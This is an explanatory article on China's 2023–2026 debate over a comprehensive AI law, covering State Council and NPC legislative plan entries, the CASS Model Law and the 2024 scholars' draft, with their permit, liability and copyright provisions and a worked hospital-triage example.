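# The debate over a comprehensive Chinese AI law, 2023 to 2025

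## What China's legislative plans said about an AI law

China regulates artificial intelligence through *targeted rules*, which usually come from ministries and agencies and each deal with one technology or use, such as recommendation algorithms. It has no *comprehensive AI law*, a single national statute that would cover AI across sectors and uses, and its officials and legal scholars have debated since 2023 whether to write one. The State Council, China's cabinet, put an "Artificial Intelligence Law" on its legislative work plan in June 2023 and again in May 2024, and two groups of scholars wrote full bills of their own. In 2025 the cabinet dropped the title from its plan, and that October the legislature added one article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. By late 2026 officials were promising to speed up comprehensive legislation but had published no draft.

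Most claims about what Beijing intended in these years are based on a few short entries in planning documents. Reporters misread the first entry within two days of its release, an easy mistake for readers who don't know how the plans work.

### How a bill becomes law

The National People's Congress (NPC) is China's legislature. Its nearly 3,000 delegates meet in full once a year, and its permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee, passes most national laws between those meetings. Bills on economic or technical regulation usually start in a ministry. Under the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), the circular containing the cabinet's legislative plan for 2025, the ministry must research and draft the bill, negotiate with every department whose work it affects, and send it to the Ministry of Justice for review. If the bill would create permits, move responsibilities between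 agencies or cost money, the ministry must first get the consent of the bodies in charge of those matters. The scholars' bill known as the Model Law would trigger this requirement because it includes a permit system and a single AI regulator. The Ministry of Justice can send a draft back, or organise the drafting itself when the Communist Party's leadership wants a major project done quickly. The State Council then approves the bill and submits it to the Standing Committee, which usually reviews it three times, at sessions months apart, before a vote.

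The State Council, China's cabinet, sorts the bills in its yearly legislative plan into two tiers. The annex for 2023, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), first lists 17 numbered bills that the cabinet intended to submit to the Standing Committee, with the ministry responsible for each. A single sentence then lists 34 more titles, unnumbered and without ministries, under the words 预备提请, "preparing to submit". These *preparatory items* are meant to be researched and drafted, but the cabinet does not commit to a reading that year.

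Preparatory items have progressed at very different rates. The National Development Planning Law was a preparatory item in 2023, was first on the submission list in 2025, and had become law by April 2026. The Telecommunications Law was also a preparatory item in 2023 and remained one in the 2026 plan, judging by the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

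The Standing Committee also has a yearly plan, with three groups: bills already under review, bills due for a first review, and preparatory projects. NPC Observer (2024), a website that follows the legislature, calls the last group "backup projects" and says the legislature will most likely enact them eventually but is unlikely to reach them that year. The lowest-priority items in this group are a short list of topics, placed after the titled laws, on which the "relevant parties" are to research and draft, with review "as circumstances allow". AI has been one of these topics since 2024.

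The yearly plans sit under a five-year plan, which the Party's central leadership must approve. The five-year plan puts bills that are "relatively ripe" in Category I, bills that need more work in Category II, and topics that still need study in Category III. In its analysis of the September 2023 plan, NPC Observer found that the previous two legislatures had on average taken up about 75% of Category I bills and 25% of Category II bills, though they did not necessarily pass them all. The Standing Committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, said the new plan could be adjusted as needed.

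Statutes can do things that lower-ranking rules cannot. They rank above the State Council's administrative regulations, which rank above the departmental rules of ministries and agencies. Departmental rules cannot create new kinds of permit and can impose only modest fines on their own authority. By August 2023 China had three sets of departmental rules on particular AI technologies, all issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China together with other agencies. The first, in force since March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms and requires services to let users switch off personalised recommendations. The second, in force since January 2023, covers "deep synthesis" (software that generates or alters text, images, voices and video) and requires labels on content that could mislead the public. The third took effect on 15 August 2023 and governs generative AI services offered to the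 public, including the legality of their training data and the content they produce.

### The entries from 2023 to 2026

The Standing Committee published its 2023 plan on 29 May. The ten new laws listed as backup projects in NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) do not include one on AI. The State Council's plan, which made headlines, followed on 6 June. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that the Standing Committee would review the bill that same year. Feng's *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023* (2023), in the South China Morning Post, likewise reported that the cabinet planned to submit an AI bill, and counted over 50 measures in the plan. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) was more careful, reporting that the cabinet had included "preparing" a draft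 and that the timeline was unclear.

The Chinese text supports Caixin's account. It lists "Artificial Intelligence Law (draft)" (人工智能法草案) as the twenty-fifth of the 34 preparatory titles, between a radio and television law and a pharmacists law. The draft is not among the 17 bills for submission. Feng's erroneous total of 51 seems to come from adding the two tiers together. The State Council (2023), in its own English summary, gave the number of draft laws for deliberation as 17 and did not mention AI.

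The cabinet's 2024 plan kept the same title at the same rank, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The NPC Standing Committee used a looser phrase, "the healthy development of artificial intelligence", in its plan for 2024 (*全国人大常委会２０２４年度立法工作计划*, 2024). It repeated the phrase in its plans for 2025 (*全国人大常委会２０２５年度立法工作计划*, 2025) and 2026 (*全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划*, 2026). Only the topic listed beside it changed, from internet governance to unlawful conduct online and then to online violence. NPC Observer (2023) provides a bilingual text of the five-year plan.

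| Date | Plan | Wording on AI | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2023 | State Council, 2023 | "Artificial Intelligence Law (draft)" | Preparatory item |
| 7 September 2023 | Standing Committee, five-year plan, in the translation by NPC Observer | "healthy development of artificial intelligence" | Closing paragraph of Category I; no titled bill |
| 8 May 2024 | NPC Standing Committee, 2024 | Legislative projects on "healthy development of artificial intelligence" | Topic at the end of the preparatory projects |
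| 9 May 2024 | State Council, 2024, as reported by Geopolitechs | "Artificial Intelligence Law (draft)" | Preparatory item |
| 18 April 2025 (final text) | NPC Standing Committee, 2025 | Same phrase as in 2024 | Same as in 2024 |
| 4 May 2025 (date of circular) | State Council, 2025 | "Advance legislative work for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" | One sentence in the main text; in neither list of bills |
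| 11 May 2026 | NPC Standing Committee, 2026 | Same phrase as in 2024 | Same as in 2024 |
| 11 May 2026 | State Council, 2026, in the translation by China IP Law Update | Comprehensive legislation for AI's healthy development "will be accelerated" | Main text; in neither list of bills |

None of the 130 titled projects in the five-year plan is an AI law. AI appears instead in a paragraph after Category I, where the Standing Committee leaves itself room for unlisted work on AI, national defence and national security. That gave AI higher priority than in the previous five-year plan, where it was a Category III topic. But the paragraph covers making, changing, repealing and interpreting laws, so either a new law or an amendment to an existing one would satisfy it. NPC Observer concluded that AI legislation would have Category I priority if it came, but that the legislature had not promised to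 consider an AI law.

The legislature did not list an AI law by title in its five-year plan or in any yearly plan from 2024 to 2026. When the State Council dropped the wording "Artificial Intelligence Law (draft)" in 2025, it was to some extent following the legislature, because it replaced those words with a phrase the Standing Committee had used in September 2023.

AI legislation also fell in rank, which is harder to explain as tidying. A preparatory item has a title and implies that the work will end in a bill. In the 2025 plan, the sentence on AI comes at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, and AI is not among the 16 bills for submission or the 25 preparatory ones. The sentence also leaves open whether the work should produce a statute or a State Council regulation, since the Chinese word for legislation, 立法, can cover both. In the same plan, the cabinet undertook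 in nearly the same words to "advance" legislation on outbound investment, and that project appeared in the 2026 plan as a State Council regulation.

Removal from the list did not cancel the proposed AI law, since the State Council told departments in the same circular to keep studying projects it had left off the plan. The published text is also marked as abridged. In its March 2025 annual report, the Standing Committee had promised more intensive research on AI legislation, according to China Daily. A long wait had already seemed likely in July 2024, when Wang Hongyu, who headed the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, gave a speech on the future law. Geopolitechs inferred from the speech that enactment was at least two to three years away. The Cybersecurity Law amendment, by contrast, was on the Standing Committee's list for first review in both 2024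 and 2025. The draft prepared for the Standing Committee's October 2025 session added provisions on AI, according to Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025).

### Official statements in 2026

In March 2026 officials were still promising research on AI legislation. China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026) reported that the Standing Committee told the full NPC it would strengthen this research. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported that the justice minister, He Rong, promised on 12 March to accelerate it.

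The State Council went further in the plan it released on 11 May. It promised to accelerate "comprehensive" AI legislation, a word absent from the sentence on AI in its 2025 plan, and to improve the rules on common elements such as data, computing power and algorithms and on key applications. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) summarised the passage similarly. But the State Council included no AI law among its 14 bills for submission or its 28 preparatory items, and the Standing Committee, whose plan came out the same day, kept AI in its lowest category. An AI law therefore ranked lower in the 2026 plans than it had in 2023.

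Later statements kept the stronger language. In late May Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, spoke of speeding up work to research and advance comprehensive AI legislation, according to 环球网's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. On 31 July Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, returned to the old title, saying that the government would speed up the legislative process for the AI law, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. The headline of IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) puts the name in the marks Chinese uses for the title of a statute. The agency returned to the subject at a press conference on 3 November, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. It added that the country still had no unified national AI statute.

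These statements carry some weight because they come from several parts of the government and agree with each other. But the planning agency does not set the Standing Committee's agenda, and a promise to accelerate is weaker than a place on a submission list. The Standing Committee approves its yearly plan in principle each December and finalises it in April, so the next regular occasion for such a listing is the 2027 plans.

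### Drafts inside and outside the government

The 2023 annex lists no drafting ministry for the AI law, as is usual for preparatory items. The Ministry of Science and Technology prepared a "framework draft" but has not published it. The name suggests an outline, several steps short of a bill that the Ministry of Justice could review. Without the text, nobody outside the government can compare official thinking with scholars' proposals.

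NPC delegates have also asked for an AI law. A delegation, or any thirty delegates together, can submit a bill at the annual session. These bills rarely come to a vote; a committee studies them and advises whether to put the subject on the agenda. Delegates submitted 269 bills in 2025, covering 145 separate projects, and more than 60% of the bills concerned projects already in the Standing Committee's plans, according to NPC Observer's *May 2025* (2025). A delegates' bill for an AI law is therefore decent evidence of demand for one, but a poor guide to what will happen next.

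Academics wrote the fullest drafts of an AI law. A team led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, published the Model Law in August 2023, two months after an AI law first appeared in the cabinet's legislative plan. A separate group, including Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, published another draft in 2024. DigiChina's English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), introduces the Model Law as an "unofficial scholars' draft". A foreign reader could easily mistake it for the government's bill because it came from a state institute so soon after the plan.

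A scholars' draft can show which options Chinese specialists take seriously, in clauses precise enough for officials and companies to object to. The scholars who write it may also advise the ministries that write the real bill. But it cannot show which options the government has chosen, as the history of China's privacy law illustrates. In 2005 a team under Zhou Hanhua, also of CASS, completed an expert draft of a personal information protection law. The legislature passed a statute on that subject in August 2021, and little of the 2005 text is visible in it. By then the drafters could draw on sixteen more years of experience with the internet and on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which did not exist in 2005.

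## The CASS Model Law: permits for listed activities and a single AI regulator

The Model Law's drafters argued that a single AI statute would help business. One of them, Wang Jun, said that consumers' distrust was holding back the AI industry and that "clear and specified obligations can significantly improve the business environment". Johanna Costigan, a writer and editor, quoted her in Webster and Zhou's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). In this forum, five contributors responded to version 1.0 for DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

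Zhou Hui made the legal case in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a collection of short essays by specialists in AI law. Zhou wrote that the low legal rank of China's targeted rules limits what they can cover and which tools they can use. These rules could not create the Model Law's permits, for example, but a State Council regulation could. The argument therefore supports higher-ranking rules, but not necessarily a statute.

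Zhou Hui's other argument is that several agencies claim the same subject and a company has to satisfy all of them, a problem Chinese writers call 九龙治水 ("nine dragons governing water"). The Model Law would create a single AI authority, with its responsibilities written into the statute. People outside the team have made the same complaint, though there is less agreement that a single regulator is the solution. Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, wrote in the same collection that companies commonly found that evaluations of large models overlapped with ethics reviews. In *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (2024), Xu and Zhang listed unclear regulatory responsibility as one of five faults in China's approach, but proposed better coordination between central and local bodies, with a role for others besides the state.

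### Developers, providers and users

Version 1.0 assigns duties according to what a person or organisation does with AI. Article 71 defines developers as those who design algorithms, label data, or train and test models. Providers offer AI, or technical support for it, commercially or to the public, so a free public service counts. Users are people and organisations that use AI. Providers have most of the duties, developers have fewer, and users have almost none.

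Qiheng Chen, a contributor to the DigiChina forum, considered this division a major advance on the 2023 generative AI rules, which treat both companies that build models and companies that sell products using them as service providers. Under the Model Law, developers must help providers with explanations and risk assessments. Chen expected this to stop developers from avoiding responsibility through contract terms or claims of business secrecy.

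The Chinese text defines developers too narrowly, as those who engage *only* (仅) in research and development, though this is hard to see in DigiChina's translation. Under a literal reading, a company that trains a model and also sells access to it is a provider and not a developer, so it would escape duties that fall on developers alone. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, because most companies that train large models also sell them.

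### The negative list, permits and filings

In Chinese investment policy, a negative list names the fields that investors may not enter freely and leaves the rest open. The Model Law adapts this idea by requiring a government permit for products and services on its list and only a filing for all others.

The national AI authority would lead the drafting of the list and update it periodically. Under Article 23, it would have to weigh how important an AI product is to economic and social development, and the harm that would follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used the product. Article 73 requires the authority to publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect.

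Two contributors to the forum objected that this gives too little guidance. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which arranged the translation, called the draft "hazy" on how the authority would compile the list and how the list would relate to existing ethics reviews. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could still hold back the technology, and found no details or criteria in the draft to prevent this. Shi's criticism is slightly too harsh, since Article 23 does name factors. But the article sets no thresholds and gives no examples, so a company could not tell from it whether its product would need a permit.

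The factors also fit AI poorly. They closely follow the formula in China's Data Security Law for grading data by importance, and data mostly does harm when somebody steals, alters or misuses it. But an AI system can do harm while working as its makers intended, for instance by giving a sick patient a low priority, and Article 23 does not mention ordinary error.

A company whose product is on the list must get a permit before it starts research and development, and before release. Under Article 25, the applicant must be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It must also have specialist staff for quality, safety, human supervision and compliance; working systems for data security and ethics review; an emergency plan; and adequate premises and funds. It submits a safety assessment, a catalogue of technical documents and summaries of its logs with its application.

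The authority first checks the papers within 10 working days. It must then decide within 45 days of accepting the application, which it can extend once by 10 days, and give written reasons for a refusal. The permit states its duration and scope. Its holder must apply again if a technical improvement, a new setting or a new group of users changes the risks. Developers revise large models often, and the draft contains no test for when a revision changes the risks enough to require a new permit.

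A provider whose product is not on the list can launch it without prior approval, but must file with the authority within 10 working days after launch. The filing includes the provider's contact details, the product's name and field of use, the types of algorithm, a safety self-assessment and a text for publication. If the documents are complete, the authority must issue a filing number within 30 working days, and the provider must display it. The provider's continuing duties include auditing its compliance at least every two years and keeping risk records for three years.

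### The National AI Office

Article 12 would make a National AI Office responsible for both the development and the management of AI, so the same body would promote the industry and regulate it. Other departments, including military ones, would have to cooperate "based on their respective responsibilities".

Shi doubted that this would end the overlap. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gave the Cyberspace Administration a coordinating role, but the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and sector regulators still supervise privacy. Shi concluded that a new office would need concrete powers to investigate, regulate and enforce, and that the law would also have to limit the existing agencies' authority.

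Version 1.0 meets the first of these conditions fairly well. The authority can make rules, organise standards, investigate breaches and fine offenders. When it finds a serious risk, it can summon a company, require it to explain itself or pay for an outside audit, and order it to suspend the activity. It can also set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under reduced liability. Version 1.0 does not meet the second condition, because Article 12 leaves every other department's responsibilities unchanged. The Cyberspace Administration could keep running its own algorithm registry beside the new filing system. Chen thought that setting the office's boundaries required first working out which harms from AI existing laws and regulators cannot deal with, which was a harder question.

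### Foundation models and human control

Article 43 gives developers of foundation models, which can be adapted to many tasks, extra duties whether or not their models are on the negative list. They must manage risks to national security and the public, set rules for the companies that build on the model, help those companies comply, and stop providing services to any that seriously break the law. They must also publish an annual social responsibility report and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development.

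Jason Zhou read Article 43 as having the independent body write the report, but the Chinese text more naturally assigns it to the developer. A company's account of its own conduct is a weaker check than an outsider's. Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which covers the largest internet platforms, has nearly the same wording but lists the outside body and the report as separate duties of the platform. Article 43 also does not specify who appoints the outside members, what they may inspect or whether they can stop a project. The draft never defines "foundation model", so the developer of a small university model might have the same duties as the developer of the largest commercial one.

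Article 4 states the general principle that people should always be able to supervise and control AI. Article 25 makes part of this principle a permit condition by requiring applicants to have specialist staff for human supervision. Article 50 requires providers of listed products to ensure that a person can intervene or take over at any time while the system runs by itself. Jason Zhou read these clauses, together with Article 43, as a sign that Chinese and foreign experts were converging on the risks of the most advanced models. Nobody has written the list of products, however, so the scope of the takeover duty is still undefined.

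### Liability and penalties

Article 66 makes developers and providers pay compensation when they fail in their duties under the law and their AI damages someone's personal rights, unless they can prove they were not at fault. Prosecutors and consumer organisations may sue when a provider's breach harms many people.

For most breaches, the authority first orders a correction, and a company that refuses faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases, the maximum rises to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue. The fine for operating without a required permit can also reach 4% of revenue. Under the draft, an offender whose compliance programme passes an evaluation can escape administrative punishment, and prosecutors may decline to charge it.

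The penalty articles contain cross-reference errors that a ministry would have to fix. Article 63 punishes work without a permit as a breach of Article 32, but the permit requirement is in Article 24. Article 32 gives the public a right to ask for explanations. The general penalty clause covers Articles 34 to 51, while the duties of developers and providers run from Article 33 to Article 50, so a company that skips the safety testing Article 33 requires before release would face no fine under that clause.

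### A worked example: sorting patients

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model on copyrighted books and articles and sells access to it, and a hospital uses the model to sort arriving patients by urgency.

The company must check the negative list before it trains anything. If the list includes large general-purpose models, the company needs a permit to train one. If it includes only medical triage, the company can train its model without a permit, but whoever provides the triage service needs one. Assuming that "developer" covers companies that also sell their models, Article 43 applies in both cases, so the company needs outside supervisors, a yearly report and rules of use for customers such as the hospital.

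Version 1.0 leaves open whether training on copyrighted text without a licence is lawful. Article 14 requires respect for intellectual property, and Article 10 commits the state to exploring intellectual property rules suited to AI. A company would have to look to the Copyright Law and the 2023 generative AI rules.

The hospital's duties depend on who operates the system.

| | Staff use the model internally | Patients use a triage service that the hospital offers |
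|---|---|---|
| Hospital's likely role | User | Provider |
| Triage off the list | The company files; the hospital does not | The hospital files its service |
| Triage on the list | The company needs a permit if it sells the model for triage; if it sells only general access, perhaps nobody does | The hospital needs a permit |
| Who can demand an explanation | The hospital, from the company | The patient, from the hospital |
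| Who may be liable under Article 66 | The company | The hospital, the company or both |

The situation in the first column is more troubling and probably more common in practice. Article 36 gives users the right to an explanation, but a patient whom a nurse has ranked with the model's help is not a user. If triage is a listed activity, the provider must make it possible for a person to take over, but no article requires the hospital to have someone monitor the model.

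The patient could turn to the Personal Information Protection Law, which has its own provisions on automated decisions. Hunter Dorwart of the law firm Bird & Bird noted this kind of overlap in the forum and added that, to Dorwart's knowledge, nobody had enforced those provisions. The two laws would also divide responsibility differently. Data protection law places the main duties on the hospital, which decides why it processes patients' data, and fewer on a company that processes data on its behalf. The Model Law places most duties on the company. Dorwart expected such mismatches to complicate contracts that divide liability between companies, and overlapping filings and security assessments to make compliance harder.

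### What versions 2.0 and 3.0 changed

The team released an interim update to the draft on 7 September 2023, three weeks after the first release, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). Version 2.0 followed on 16 April 2024. Its drafters came from 20 academies and universities and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* (2025) reported that the team released version 3.0 on 29 March 2025.

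The biggest revisions concerned open-source models, which anyone may use and modify. Chen had complained that version 1.0 did not treat them separately, even though the researchers who release them may lack the money for continuing compliance. Version 1.0 counted people who offer AI to the public for free as providers, so these researchers would have had to file, keep logs and commission audits. According to Zhou Hui, version 2.0 allows liability to be reduced or waived, under certain conditions, for people who supply free, open-source AI. Filing would apply only to services that are not on the permit list and have more than a certain number of users, and pure research would be exempt. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) quoted the economist Liu Gang, who welcomed the planned open-source communities and guidelines and thought the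 new version set clearer legal boundaries for business.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, described the move from version 1.0 to 2.0 as a turn towards incentives for innovation, with tax benefits for companies that invest in safety. All five appear to have helped draft version 3.0, so theirs is partly an insiders' view. Version 2.0 also added some duties for state bodies and platform operators.

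On copyright, Zhou Hui of the team proposed both a statutory licence, which lets developers use works without permission but requires them to pay, and fair use, which requires neither permission nor payment. Version 3.0 recommends clearer fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models, according to MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025). That would not obviously help the company in the example, which sells access to its model. The company might gain more from version 3.0's safe harbour, which limits generative AI providers' liability for infringement.

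Zhou Hui partly addressed data protection by suggesting that personal-information duties be eased during the development of foundation models, but this would not reconcile the two sets of roles. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, a summary by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, describes a procedure added in version 3.0 for checking whether new and existing legal instruments suit AI as it changes. Officials could use it to find conflicts with data protection law, but would still have to resolve them.

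Version 3.0 also includes rights for end users and recommendations on medical AI, both of which are relevant to the hospital. It defines a user as version 1.0 did, judging by the quotation in Liu and Ma's *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* (2025). Liu and Ma argued that professional users whose work creates high risks should have duties of their own, such as managing risk, checking the quality of the data they enter and maintaining the system. Such a rule would cover a hospital whose staff use the model internally.

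The drafters kept the negative list in both revisions. Zhou Hui explained that they had wanted to avoid dividing AI into risk levels by unclear standards, which would unsettle companies' plans and raise their costs. Once a list exists, it is easier to apply than risk levels, but until then companies face the same uncertainty. Neither Zhou Hui's essay nor the drafters' summaries of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) and version 3.0 mention criteria for what goes on the list.

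The regulator's powers also remained unsettled. Version 2.0 set out the regulator's responsibilities more fully and gave it a committee of ethics experts, but Zhou Hui's account does not mention taking any power away from an existing agency. Scholars have little reason to name the agencies that should lose power, but a ministry drafting the official bill would have to name them and win their consent.

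## The 2024 scholars' draft: promotion, rights and heavier duties for critical AI

Seven researchers published a second full bill, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), on 16 March 2024, a month before version 2.0 of the Model Law. Its 96 articles include no permit list. Companies could release an AI product without government approval unless another law required it, and heavier duties would apply to systems that officials identify as *critical AI*. Six of the drafters teach at universities, among them Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law. The seventh is Cheng Ying, the researcher who reported companies' complaint that model evaluations overlapped with ethics reviews.

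The draft begins with general principles and a long chapter on promoting the industry (Articles 14–31), followed by chapters on users' rights (32–40), companies' duties (41–57) and supervision (58–68). Articles 69–77 contain special rules for nine kinds of AI, including judicial and medical AI. The remaining articles cover international cooperation, liability and definitions.

### What the drafters wanted from a statute

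In the essay collection where Zhou Hui defended the Model Law, Zhang Linghan argued that China was still catching up in AI and that failing to develop was the greatest security risk, so a law should lighten companies' duties and leave room for mistakes. The promotion chapter of the scholars' draft offers public computing power for small companies, open government data, tax credits and support for AI insurance. But most of its articles say only that the state "encourages" or "supports" something, so companies would have nothing to enforce, and the government can already do much of this through ordinary policy.

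Other parts of the draft do need a higher-ranking law. Han Xuzhi, another drafter, pointed out that the Cyberspace Administration's remit had limited its rules to AI services, and said a statute should also cover products such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. The draft would also add a copyright exception, which the Copyright Law allows only through a statute or a State Council regulation. It would also presume some companies to be at fault when their AI causes harm, which the Civil Code allows only through a statute. That presumption is a better argument for a statute than the Model Law's permits, which do not need one.

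### How a system becomes critical AI

Article 50 classifies AI as critical if it is used in critical information infrastructure, meaning systems such as power or banking networks whose failure would endanger national security or the public. It also covers AI that significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models that reach "a certain level" of computing power, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and scale of use. The article gives no figures for that level, and the draft, like the Model Law, does not define a foundation model. Other laws and State Council regulations could add to the list of critical AI.

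Officials must also identify the system as critical. Article 62 requires the state to organise this work and announce the results, and Article 53 gives a provider seven working days after notice to register on a national platform. Wang and colleagues concluded that the heavier duties begin only with this designation, which spares companies costs in the early stages. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 51, which requires companies to plan and build security measures together with the system. A developer that waited for the notice would start that work too late.

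The draft would require developers and providers of critical AI to set up a security department and publish the contact details of a responsible person (Article 52). They must assess risks at least once a year and report to the authorities (Article 54). They must also disclose risks to users, give them the means to supervise the system effectively (Article 55), and prepare an emergency plan (Article 56). Officials may test critical AI at random and commission outside audits.

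Most of these duties closely follow the State Council's 2021 regulation on critical information infrastructure, including the yearly assessment and the duty to report a merger. That regulation protects networks against attack and breakdown. The draft addresses other failures, such as a triage model that runs securely but ranks patients badly, mainly through human supervision and the risk assessments.

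Developers and providers of non-critical AI have lighter duties. Before supplying a product, they must complete a risk assessment that covers bias, effects on individuals and whether an ethics review took place (Article 42). They may do the assessment themselves, but must repeat it after significant changes and keep the report for three years. They must also report major incidents, and providers must label AI-generated content.

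Article 95 excludes personal and family use, scientific research, and free, open-source AI from the law. Han argued that people who release open models cannot effectively control what others do with them, and that university laboratories should not have to carry out the law's risk assessments. But the open-source exclusion has no size limit, so a free model large enough to count as critical AI would be exempt from every duty in the draft. Version 2.0 of the Model Law offers open-source AI only conditional relief.

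### Rights for users and for people who never touch the system

Users have the right to know a product's purpose, main workings, limits and risks (Article 33), and may refuse or withdraw from AI unless it is part of the product's basic function. Under Article 35, anyone whose rights an AI product may significantly affect, including non-users, can demand an explanation from the provider, reject a decision made solely by AI, and ask for a new one with human participation. If the provider refuses or delays, that person can sue (Article 40).

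The draft would bar employers from punishing or dismissing workers solely on the basis of AI (Article 37). The word "solely" weakens both articles because the draft does not say how much human review is enough. A manager who glances at a score and signs the form has arguably made the decision.

Yang Jianjun wanted the law to ban certain uses of AI, such as giving individuals a social rating or detecting their emotions at work and in education. The draft contains no such bans. Article 76 permits AI in social credit scoring as long as it does not infringe people's equal access to public services.

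### Copyright in training data and in AI-assisted works

When the draft appeared, Chinese law had not settled whether a developer may train a model on unlicensed works. *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024) found no reported court case on the question. Article 24 of the draft would allow such training without permission or payment if the use differs from the data's original purpose or function, does not affect the data's normal use, and does not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. The developer would also have to mark the data's source conspicuously.

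Cheng explained that companies wanted this because Chinese developers trained large models mostly on foreign open-source datasets, and copyright made it hard to include commercial data or academic databases such as CNKI in Chinese ones. Efforts to build Chinese datasets therefore relied mainly on local government portals and major news sites.

An introductory note to the English translation describes the draft as allowing training on copyrighted material "in most cases". Whether this is right depends on how courts would read the condition about harm to owners. Training should usually pass the test of a different purpose, since people write novels to be read, not to supply statistics about language. But a publisher that sells training licences could argue that free use destroys its market, and that argument gets stronger as more publishers sell them. Marking sources is practical for a few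 hundred datasets but much harder for millions of web pages. Article 24 does not specify where the mark should go, whether the developer must have obtained its copies lawfully, or whether an author can opt out.

The statutory licence that Zhou Hui proposed for the Model Law would at least have developers pay authors.

Article 36 applies the ordinary tests of the Copyright Law and the Patent Law to works made with AI and ties protection to the user's contribution to the final result. Only a person or a legal entity can hold the right, which belongs to the user unless a clear agreement with the provider gives it to someone else. If AI generated most of the content, the user must disclose that.

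Courts had been moving the same way, if unevenly. McLellan and colleagues describe a 2018 case in which the Beijing Internet Court refused copyright to an article generated by software. In 2023 the same court granted copyright to a person who had made a picture with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using tens of lines of prompts and several rounds of adjustment. Neither ruling binds other courts. Article 36 would give all courts the same principle but leave them to decide how much human work is enough. According to Zhou Hui, version 2.0 of the Model Law also provides for special rules on protecting AI-generated output.

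### Regulators, penalties and liability

The 2024 scholars' draft creates no AI office. Existing departments would supervise AI in their own fields, under a national coordination mechanism (Articles 58–60). Cheng wanted the law to leave room for later changes in how government organises AI regulation, which may explain why the draft creates no new office. This arrangement would be easier to get through the government than the Model Law's, because no ministry would have to give up power, but it would do less to reduce overlap between departments. The draft calls all of them "the main oversight departments for AI", so a company with a duty to report may not know which one to report to. Cheng also called for a unified system of evaluation and review, but Article 42 only requires the risk assessment to check whether an ethics review took place.

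Companies would face much the same fines as under the Model Law, except that the maximum share of turnover would be 5% instead of 4%. The authorities would also confiscate illegal income. They could fine managers responsible for a serious breach up to 1 million yuan and bar them from senior posts for a time (Article 82). Companies with effective compliance systems could get lighter penalties if they cooperate (Article 93).

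A provider's liability depends on whether its AI is critical. A provider of ordinary AI pays compensation if it failed in its duties under the law, while a provider of critical AI pays unless it can prove that it was not at fault (Article 85). The article mentions only providers, although Wang and colleagues describe developers as bearing this presumption of fault. Users pay when they are at fault (Article 86), and an injured person can also claim against the producer and seller of a defective product (Article 88). A company that supplies a foundation model shares liability for illegal uses of it only if it knew or should have known about them and did nothing, and it is exempt if the model is open-source (Article 90). When a user infringes someone's rights with an AI service, the provider can limit its liability by acting promptly on the victim's notice (Article 87).

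Courts have since adopted parts of this approach without a statute. The Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University, interviewed in CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), said the guidance bases liability on fault and can exempt open-source AI. The legislature would still have to enact a presumption of fault for critical AI.

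### The hospital under the two drafts

Take again the company that trains a general-purpose model on copyrighted text, and the hospital that uses it to sort arriving patients.

The company needs no permit to train or sell its model. It can use the books and articles for free if it meets the conditions of Article 24, and it must assess the model's risks before selling access. Article 77 probably also applies. It requires developers of "general AI" to assess safety regularly and report the results. The draft defines general AI as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that works in several fields.

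Triage can determine whether a patient lives, so officials could designate a product sold for that purpose as critical AI. The case is less clear if a hospital buys general access to a model and uses it for triage, because officials would have to decide whether one dangerous use makes the whole model critical. Zhang and colleagues give no rule for deciding this.

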